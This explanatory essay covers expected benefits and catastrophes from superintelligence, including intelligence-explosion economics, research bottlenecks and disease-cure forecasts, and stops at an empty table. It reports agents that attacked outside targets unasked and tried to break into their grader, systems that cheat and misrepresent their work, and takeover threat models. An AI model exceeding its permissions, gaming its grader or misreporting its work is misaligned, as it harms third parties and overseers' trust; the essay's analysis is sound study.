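# Benefits and Catastrophes Expected from Superintelligence: How the Scenarios Are Argued and Assessed

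## What superintelligence means and what it is said to bring

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive fields. People who work on AI expect such systems to bring very large benefits and very large harms, and often the same person expects both. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described both in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He also wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (systems that pursue a task by taking a series of actions on their own, such as running code) could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a botnet, a large set of hacked computers controlled remotely as a group. He put the possible damage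 at hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei wrote simply of "AI" in both passages, but the two differ in how capable the systems would have to be, so the terms need some care.

### Superintelligence, AGI and powerful AI

Many writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as any intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. This excludes a chess program, which is superhuman only at chess, and a system that matches competent professionals at everything but does not far outperform them. Bostrom wrote that such an intellect might think as people do but much faster, think better than people can at any speed, or consist of a great many lesser minds that work together unusually well.

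Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term AGI for systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. It gives two thresholds for superintelligence. An AI might surpass the brightest human minds in all domains, or it might surpass the combined intelligence of humanity. The second threshold is much higher, because humanity regularly designs, tests and manufactures vaccines, which one brilliant person cannot do alone.

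"Powerful AI" is Amodei's term, from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, for AI that is smarter than top experts in most fields, can work alone for long periods and runs in very many copies. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each copy need only be somewhat better than the best specialists, since much of the strength comes from numbers. Whether a million such copies would amount to superintelligence depends on whether one judges a single copy or the whole group. On Bostrom's view, the group could count.

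The forecast about disease assumes powerful AI, and most arguments about extinction assume superintelligence in the full sense. The botnet warning assumes neither, because a swarm that was very good at breaking into computers but poor at everything else could still do the damage.

### How the two-sided expectation arose

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, published the core argument for expecting superintelligence. He argued that a machine that surpassed any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does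 that research better. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but that it would be beneficial only if it were docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The field then lost standing, and Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that "AI" was a disreputable label from roughly 1975 to 1995. When Bostrom took up Good's argument in 2014, he focused mostly on the condition about control and the worry that nobody could call back a superintelligence released with the wrong aims.

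Company leaders came to believe that superintelligence could bring both benefits and catastrophe. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's Sam Altman nevertheless wrote in his essay *Reflections*, which Amadori and colleagues quote, that his company was starting to aim beyond AGI, for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

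In January, Amodei (2026) explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that his earlier essay on benefits had described a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks, and that the new one was about getting there. The best-known optimistic scenario therefore assumes a good deal of safety. In July, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which offers the prospect of a "dramatically better future" and in the same paragraph warns of progress that outruns people's ability to understand or control the systems.

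In late 2026 the strongest systems excel at some intellectual work and are uneven at the rest. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November of the hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. According to the article, he found the proof with Claude, and two organisations that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its library certified it a day later. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged in *AI #197* that GPT 6.2 Astra, the newest frontier model, had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways.

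Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concluded from the proof that "superintelligence is arriving," in a 22 November post, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes. He expected AI to become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field. He also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are, though he believed a good future was still possible if the whole industry changed course. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he thinks AI research demands much less intellect than proving the Riemann Hypothesis did, so AI should soon be able to automate it. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued that AI should extend what people can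 do and leave them in charge, and gave this as their reason both for building AI and for limiting it.

Such statements are good evidence of what insiders believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. The speakers see unreleased systems that outsiders do not, but they also sell them. Two weeks before Amodei's latest essay, Anthropic went public in what The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* calls the biggest initial offering in history. Amodei himself notes that critics accuse his company of hype, "doomerism" and seeking rules that suit it. Some scientists reject the premise altogether. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quotes in its report on Wang's post, sees no risk of superintelligence and thinks the danger lies in the people who control the software.

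### From large benefit to existential catastrophe

Predicted outcomes range from large benefit to existential catastrophe. Large benefit means cures for most diseases, much faster economic growth, and abundant energy and food. Modest change means that workers use AI for parts of their jobs, output rises somewhat, and life goes on much as it did after earlier waves of automation. Disruption is serious harm that existing institutions can absorb, such as a period of high unemployment or a week-long payment network failure. A catastrophe is harm on a national or global scale from which society can still recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

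An existential outcome differs from a catastrophic one in that humanity can't recover from it, however many people die. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential, since the survivors could rebuild. A takeover that killed no one would be existential if it left nobody able to change how the world is run ever again.

These outcomes can also occur together. AI could cure cancers and put a large part of the workforce out of a job in the same decade, and a year of rapid growth could end in a catastrophe. A forecast of large benefits and a forecast of large harms are therefore not arguments against each other.

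### Accident, misuse and misalignment

Harm can reach the bad end of the range by different routes, and the remedies differ with the route.

An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user intended. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to delete old test files, and the agent, trying to do its job, wipes the live patient records because the two folders have nearly the same name. Better checks and backups would help.

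Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to help cause harm. For example, a criminal might have an agent find a flaw in a hospital's network, lock the records and demand a ransom. The agent may be doing exactly what its user asked, so making it more obedient would make things worse.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not want. Amodei gives a real example from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, working on a cybersecurity test, attacked outside targets without being asked to, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that graded them. Misalignment overlaps with accident, because harm from a misaligned system is usually harm that no person intended. But the agents competently pursued something they should not have been after, whereas the hospital's folder was deleted by mistake. With more skill,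 the agents would have done more harm.

Some harms fit none of these categories. Millions of people could lose their wages to AI systems that do good work cheaply, even if every system behaves as its owner wishes. Amodei therefore lists economic disruption separately from loss of control and misuse.

### Dominance, extinction and replacement

The choice of outcome reflects broader views of what AI will be. Amadori and colleagues sorted experts' public statements into three such views, which they call doctrines.

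The dominance doctrine holds that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to overpower everyone else. AI systems take over the research that improves AI, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses those systems to develop missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, or cyberattacks that disable an opponent's means of striking back. This lets it disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, states this view most clearly; he thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. The argument assumes that the leader keeps control of its own machines and that someone accountable keeps control of the leader. Amadori and colleagues point out that a small group controlling such a system could overthrow the government that had won the race.

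Those who hold the extinction doctrine agree about the speed and power of superintelligence but deny that anyone is on course to control it. They expect it to arrive before researchers know how to give it the aims they want, and to outplan every attempt to stop it, so that people die out or permanently lose their say in what happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the subject since the early 2000s, fits this position best. Amadori and colleagues also cite the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell for it.

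Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some or most human tasks, but humanity, states, markets and ownership survive. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is its clearest representative, and the investor Marc Andreessen argues for an optimistic version in which work changes and there is more of it. Others who hold this view expect mass unemployment, or propaganda and surveillance on a scale that could severely weaken democracy. Many of them think present methods will not reach AGI without further scientific breakthroughs.

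Most of this disagreement comes from two questions. The first is whether AI will exceed people by so much that existing economic and political arrangements no longer constrain it. People who answer no predict replacement. For those who answer yes, the second question is whether AI's makers will be able to control it. Those who think so predict dominance, and the rest predict extinction.

The scheme has weaknesses. Its inventors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and for the AI company Conjecture, so they are not neutral. In their 2026 conference version, Amadori and colleagues concede that many experts hedge between the doctrines. Amodei is the extreme case. They cite him on turning a temporary lead in AI into a lasting one, which is a dominance argument; they list his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of disaster under extinction; and they treat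 *Machines of Loving Grace* as a replacement essay. The essay's prediction of a world without most diseases hardly fits the replacement doctrine's claim that AI will bring no radically new capabilities. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis also weakens that claim, at least in mathematics, but it has little bearing on whether states and markets will survive, which is the larger part of the doctrine.

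### The parts of a scenario

A scenario is a causal story that leads from a capability to an outcome. Beneficial and catastrophic scenarios have the same parts. An AI system must be able to do something, and it or its user must then do it. Bottlenecks, the steps that more intelligence does not speed up, will slow or stop the process. If the process is completed, the outcome has some size, and the whole scenario has some probability.

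| Part | Curing most diseases | Taking over the internet | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Biology beyond the best experts | Finding and exploiting software flaws at scale | Planning that defeats all human opposition |
| Action | Designing and selecting treatments | Spreading a botnet and holding on to it | Taking the resources people live on |
| Bottlenecks | Experiments, trials on patients, delivery | Repairs, isolated networks, limits on computing power | Physical control of energy and industry |
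| Outcome | Patients recover | Online services fail | Nobody survives |
| Size | Most major diseases | Hundreds of billions of dollars (Amodei) | All present and future people |
| Probability | None given by Amodei | None given by Amodei | From 0 (LeCun) to over 95 per cent (Yudkowsky), as Amadori and colleagues list them |

The last row has empty places because Amodei dated both of his predictions but gave no probability for either, saying only that each "could" happen. The date in the botnet warning, 2027, is when a swarm could be able to seize the internet. Such a swarm may never try, or may try and fail. Neither prediction is a forecast yet, because a forecast needs both a date and a probability.

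A probability of this kind also depends on what people do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to describing AI as a gamble with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. The objection is fair and applies to the benefits as well, since a cure needs someone to fund the trials. An estimate therefore means little without stated assumptions about what people will do in the meantime.

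Optimists and sceptics about speed disagree most often about bottlenecks. Wang wrote in his post that intelligence is no longer what keeps models from greatly surpassing people in every field, and that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". He took this as a sign that little remains to be done, but it can equally mean that the slow part has only started. Computers checked the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof in about a day, but no laboratory can find out that quickly whether a new drug damages the liver after two years of use.

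## How machine intelligence could speed up research, and what would slow it

Most predictions of large benefits or harms from superintelligence rest on the premise that abundant machine intelligence will compress decades of research into years. For example, a general cure for cancer and a weapon nobody has thought of yet would both require a great deal of new science.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the scale of the claim by imagining the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The first person would walk on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet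 ultimatum. People would still think at their normal speed, so MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the decade to a century in which technology kept its real pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### A century of research in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their argument that something like this could happen with growth rates. The effective number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI was growing far faster when they wrote, in early 2025. Each year developers used about 4.5 times as much computing power in their largest training runs, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these gains come to more than tenfold a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that they cut the computing needed to run a model of fixed ability to about a tenth. The supply of chips for running models also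 grew about 2.5 times a year. With 2.5 times as many chips, each able to run ten times as many AI workers, the number of AI workers would grow 25 times a year. That is an increase of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate.

Rapid growth in AI research effort makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the world's research. But AI could reach parity, meaning that it contributes as much research effort as all human researchers together. A year after that, at the same growth rates, it would contribute 25 times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one.

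A century of progress in a decade would take much more than ten times the research effort, because research has diminishing returns. People make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate one another's work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a hundredfold increase in their number speeds up progress only about thirtyfold. Using estimates of both effects from economic history, they calculate that effort would have to jump about 21-fold to make progress ten times faster, then grow by 40 per cent a year to maintain that pace. Together, the jump and ten years of growth amount to roughly a 600-fold increase, or about one doubling a year.

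Even their conservative scenario yields far more than that. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing by the time of parity, that AI sets off no feedback loop in its own development, and that the other trends slow down. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for laboratories and experiments, and conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if nobody agrees to slow down.

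The argument is less secure than its huge margin suggests, because it depends on how extra thinking turns into discoveries at quantities of thinking nobody has ever observed. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this in a footnote. If the tasks that many researchers can share are done first, and further researchers then add less and less, a ten-million-fold increase in thinking would make technology grow by about 20 per cent a year, compared with the roughly 15 per cent needed for a tenfold speed-up. That estimate does not yet allow for the easy ideas running out, and they admit that the case no longer seems clear.

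### When AI does the AI research

Recursive self-improvement could raise the growth rates themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes how this would work. Once AI does AI research as well as an expert, at today's running costs, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The AI researchers would improve the software, which would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers to improve it further. This cycle could repeat quickly without new hardware, because a company can put new software to work almost at once, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

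Whether software progress speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort put in so far. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, so that each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. Twice as large a workforce then works on each doubling as on the one before, so whether the next doubling comes faster depends on how much more effort it takes.

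| r | Work needed, compared with the last doubling | AI workforce, compared with the last doubling | Time taken, compared with the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | The same |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 0.7 times |

If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. Software still improves when r is below 1, but more and more slowly, because the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

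Chan and colleagues cite central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. The uncertainty is large. MacAskill and Moorhouse, drawing on earlier estimates, gave the loop only about an even chance of accelerating.

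A more awkward problem is that the historical data come from years when researchers had more and more chips to experiment with. Researchers test an idea by training models with it, usually small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If every idea needs its own experiment, a thousand times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them, and making the researchers cleverer would add little.

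How much the need for experimental computing would slow research depends on whether small experiments reveal what works in large models. If experiments have to grow along with the models, Chan and colleagues tentatively conclude from limited data that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. If researchers can extrapolate from small tests, as they already do for some questions, such an explosion remains possible. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace experimental computing, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

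The time needed to build each new generation of AI sets another limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines simple models in which capability reaches infinity on a definite date. He knows of nobody in the field who expects this to happen literally, but the models shape how people imagine the process. Ord proves that such growth is impossible unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero, however much better each generation is than the last. At present, a large training run can take three months or more. Developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, though nobody knows how much improvement this allows. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, but Ord thinks this would probably end once the time between generations could shrink no further.

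The loop might also improve only some of the things that matter. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the code that runs calculations on chips. If it already reaches half of the best possible efficiency, AI can double that efficiency only once. They call the result a growth spurt, a real acceleration that stalls once progress depends mostly on the parts AI can't improve. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar case from practical experience, though its writer expects momentous and destabilising changes within a few years. The essay argues that the more agents and computing power a company uses on a problem, the more repetition and waste it gets, so progress may be closer to linear than exponential.

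### What more intelligence does not speed up

The same difficulty runs through all research, and a short formula shows how severe it can be:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster it makes that share. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the reasoning in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer speeds it up less than people hope.

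In a hypothetical 100-week project, people spend 80 weeks reading, calculating and writing code, and 20 waiting for an experiment. AI that works 100 times faster would cut the 80 weeks to 0.8, so the project would take 20.8 weeks, making it about 4.8 times faster. If the experiment took only 5 of the original 100 weeks, the project would take 5.95 weeks, making it about 17 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would raise these speed-ups only to 5 and 20. To fit a century of research into a decade, AI that is 100 times faster would have to take over about 91 per cent of the work.

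MacAskill and Moorhouse get their much larger numbers partly because they use a different formula to account for experiments. Their formula assumes that thinking supplies 70 per cent of research and physical inputs 30 per cent, and that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. Ten thousand times as much thinking in unchanged laboratories then speeds up research more than a hundredfold at first. With the same 70 per cent share, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of 3.3 times. The underlying disagreement is about how far better thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists can't settle this for science as a whole, because the answer is very different for pure mathematics than for the long-term safety of a drug.

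In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gave the most useful list of what would keep part of research slow. He named five things that would limit even a powerful AI that could take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed.

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals grow at a fixed rate, and machines and people take time to respond.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence does not produce the missing measurements by itself.
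- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a superb intelligence might see only slightly further ahead than a person with an ordinary computer.
- Human institutions and habits get in the way, from laws and clinical trials to plain unwillingness to change.
- Physical law is absolute. No signal travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Several of these obstacles already affect AI itself. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers are therefore turning to data that models generate and check themselves. This works well for code and mathematics, but it is less clear that it works for biology. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham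 and colleagues cite.

Amodei expects some of the limits to loosen with time. A good enough biologist may learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or build an instrument to collect the missing data. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if experiments were scarce and thinking were abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the best experiments, and replacing others with simulations. This is a good but partial reply to the bottleneck formula, which assumes a fixed list of steps. If better planning halves the 20 weeks of waiting in the example, the speed-up rises from 4.8 to about 9. But someone has to find out in each field whether the waiting can be halved, and no existing simulation of a living body makes animal tests unnecessary. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, expects superintelligence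 to remove many of today's bottlenecks and to run into new ones.

### The evidence from 2026

The speedup should appear first in AI research, because the work is mostly digital and AI companies know it better than any other field. These companies have begun to publish measures of the speedup, and the main ones are collected in Chan et al. and Cunningham et al.

| Measure | Company | Change | Weakness |
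|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | Anthropic | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026 | Much code is routine |
| Share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | From 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | More lines need not mean more results |
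| Gain in productivity, as staff estimated it | Anthropic | About fourfold in April 2026 | People judge their own speed badly |
| Share of research computing spent on running coding models internally | OpenAI | A hundredfold in the six months to July 2026 | It measures spending, from an unknown starting point |

The trend is steep on every line, but none of these figures measures how much faster research has become. A company could have AI write nearly all of its code and still wait just as long for its experiments. Staff estimates come closest, but they vary considerably. Technical workers in a wider survey estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure. In an influential 2025 experiment, AI made engineers slower.

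The companies and their critics also disagree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and states that "we are not there yet". METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, notes that others use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, which would mean that recursive self-improvement began some time ago.

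Direct tests of AI on research tasks have had mixed results. AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but they fail most complex debugging problems. GPT-6 still fails some that OpenAI's experienced researchers solve in hours or days. In April 2026 Anthropic compared its Mythos Preview model with human researchers on decisions in AI research, and the model did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. One automated system produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. But Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra made four attempts at autonomous research and found AI weak both at choosing ideas and at carrying them out. AI systems do best where they quickly get a score that shows whether they are right, and much of research provides no such score.

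Cunningham and colleagues made the most careful attempt to work out whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that AI progress would accelerate even if nobody added staff or chips. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is r, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises with better algorithms, and the third is how much research effort rises with capability. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and find that it rises by 6.5 points whenever algorithms become about 2.7 times more efficient. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

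Improvements in AI models seem to have raised staff productivity too little for the feedback loop to sustain itself. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over the same period, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. The fourfold figure is very probably too high, so the true gain per point was probably lower still.

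The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, though. If r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold drops to about 8 per cent, which the same 9 per cent would exceed. The average over 16 points may also be lower than the value for the latest ones, since each new model appears to help researchers more than the one before. But OpenAI's hundredfold growth in coding use means that research inputs are probably growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r. Two of the paper's authors describe the estimate in METR's note as very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The companies have never released most of the data that would narrow the range, such as how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

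Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could rapidly become better at AI research without improving as much at anything else. They wrote in September that long-standing problems in mathematics might be solved while messier fields progressed slowly. Two months later Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathematics is close to the ideal case for the bottleneck formula, with p nearly 1, because computers can check the results. The Lean certification is very good evidence that the proof is correct, but it does not show how much of the discovery was Claude's and how much Alpöge's.

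### Whether adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the whole debate focuses too much on invention. A new AI method changes the economy only after it is turned into useful products, people adopt them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. These later stages have been slow for past technologies. Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because they first had to rebuild their factories to replace one central steam engine with a motor at each machine. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be as important as electricity was and will take about as long to change the economy.

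They add that people have good reason to go slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the same doubt among scholars of international security, who point out that a brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production. Technologik, in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls these obstacles structural and says that developing models faster does not remove them.

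The argument that adoption will be slow is convincing for hospitals but much less so for AI companies. Anthropic's researchers are the first users of the better coding agents they build. AI's share of research work rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, which, even on a generous measure, is faster than factories took up electric motors. Slow adoption could still leave the loop short of money, since the companies need paying customers to afford more chips. But investors who expect future returns can fund them for a long time, and the software loop needs few new chips if it works at all.

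A second reply is that powerful AI would require less rebuilding. Amodei defines it as able to use everything a remote worker uses, including a keyboard, a screen and the internet, so an employer could in principle give it an existing job. That would avoid much of the delay seen with electric motors. But the employer would need to be able to leave the system unsupervised for days, and Chan and colleagues report that present systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work.

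MacAskill and Moorhouse defend their claim differently, by treating overall progress as an average over all fields. A century's worth of advances could then arrive in a decade even if medicine stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation moved fast enough. This saves the claim but makes it less interesting, because a hundred years of progress in mathematics would be of little use to someone waiting for a medical treatment.

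### Why one capability serves both cure and harm

Nielsen, a physicist who wrote a textbook on neural networks and later came to doubt whether he should work on AI, argues that the benefits and dangers arrive together. The same understanding of how something works lets people change it for good or for harm. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them. Von Neumann was thinking mainly of nuclear energy and climate control. Nielsen's own examples include mousepox, a mouse virus that researchers accidentally made far more lethal, raising fears that someone could do the same to smallpox.

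According to Nielsen, superintelligence would add to this in two ways. It might act against people on its own initiative, and it might shorten the time until a small group can cause a catastrophe with cheap and simple means. He thinks people worry too much about the first and too little about the second. In his view, what matters is how much power the system confers, whoever directs it, and even a perfectly obedient system would be disastrous if a doomsday cult controlled it.

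One objection is that the same power also builds defences, and that humanity has survived every dangerous technology so far. Nielsen accepts that much depends on circumstances. A pathogen that would devastate one population does little to another that is already immune, and an effective missile shield has different consequences if it is built before the missiles. He still expects that someone will eventually discover a cheap way to cause disaster if science carries on under present institutions, though he offers this as a judgement and doesn't try to prove it. He suspects that physicists and chemists find it more plausible than economists do because they have a better sense of how much about the physical world is still undiscovered.

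The bottlenecks can also slow defence more than attack. Chan and colleagues think the two might keep pace in computer security, where both are mostly software. In biology, AI could speed up the design of a virus and a vaccine equally, but defence could still fall behind because the virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, test it, ship it and inject each person.

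## Curing disease, from discovery to treated patients

AI company leaders promise medical benefits more often than any other kind, and they give dates for them. The slow steps are also easiest to see in medicine, because a drug has to work in people, who take time to fall ill, recover or develop side effects.

### What the forecasts promise

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the five to ten years after it arrives. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026. He guessed at the results disease by disease, and warned that the details would almost certainly prove wrong.

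| Condition | Amodei's prediction in 2024 | Exceptions he allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Eradication everywhere, which depends on poverty and inequality |
| Cancer | At least 95 per cent fewer deaths and new cases | Some rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most by embryo screening, and perhaps cures for most people already affected, by gene editing | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells |
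| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, probably by fairly simple means | Damage that has already occurred |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it, including depression and schizophrenia | Conditions rooted in the structure of the brain, which may be harder |
| Heart disease, diabetes and most other ailments | Improved treatment | None stated |
| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | No guarantee that biology permits people to live as long as they want |

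"Cure" therefore covers several things. A way to prevent Alzheimer's would do little for someone who already has it, and a 95 per cent fall in cancer deaths would still leave some people dying of cancer.

Amodei regards the list as radical but in line with past trends. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades, so he thinks medicine would eliminate most cancer this century anyway. But a century at 2 per cent a year would cut the death rate by 87 per cent, and a cut of 95 per cent would take almost 150 years. Past trends give even less support for doubling the human lifespan. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century largely because fewer children died, a gain that can't be repeated. Another doubling would require slowing ageing, as Amodei acknowledges. He points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and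 to turtles that live for 200 years. Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025) reports that he told the World Economic Forum in January that the doubling could come as soon as 2030.

Amodei was more cautious in the summer of 2026. At an Anthropic event on 30 June, with drug company executives on stage, he did not expect the great compression within the next two years and said it might come a decade from now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية*. In July he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he believed AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

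He made the boldest version of this prediction on 10 November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's share sale. Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'* quotes him saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He dropped the exceptions he made in 2024, and he now predicted that heart disease would disappear, where before he had predicted only better treatment. Nothing in the public record of drug trials between June and November explains the change.

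Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind and runs the drug design company Isomorphic Labs, promises more than Amodei. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he says the end of disease is within reach in the next decade and expects AI to cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. In November 2026 he said Isomorphic's mission was to "Solve All Disease", according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?*. "All" is a stronger claim than Amodei's "most", and the slogan comes without a definition of a solved disease.

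### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that researchers think a drug could act on to change the course of a disease. Most targets are proteins. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target and refine it until it is potent, stable and safe enough to try. Researchers then test it on cells and animals. If the results are good, they test it in people in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In phase II, researchers look for signs that the drug works, typically in one hundred to a few hundred patients. In phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Regulators then decide whether to approve it.

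*How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, estimates the length and failure rate of each stage of drug development. The estimates are old, but they cover the whole path using a consistent method. The table's first and last rows and its two columns on AI are additions to these estimates.

| Stage | Typical duration | Share that fails | What AI could improve | What AI can't remove |
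|---|---|---|---|---|
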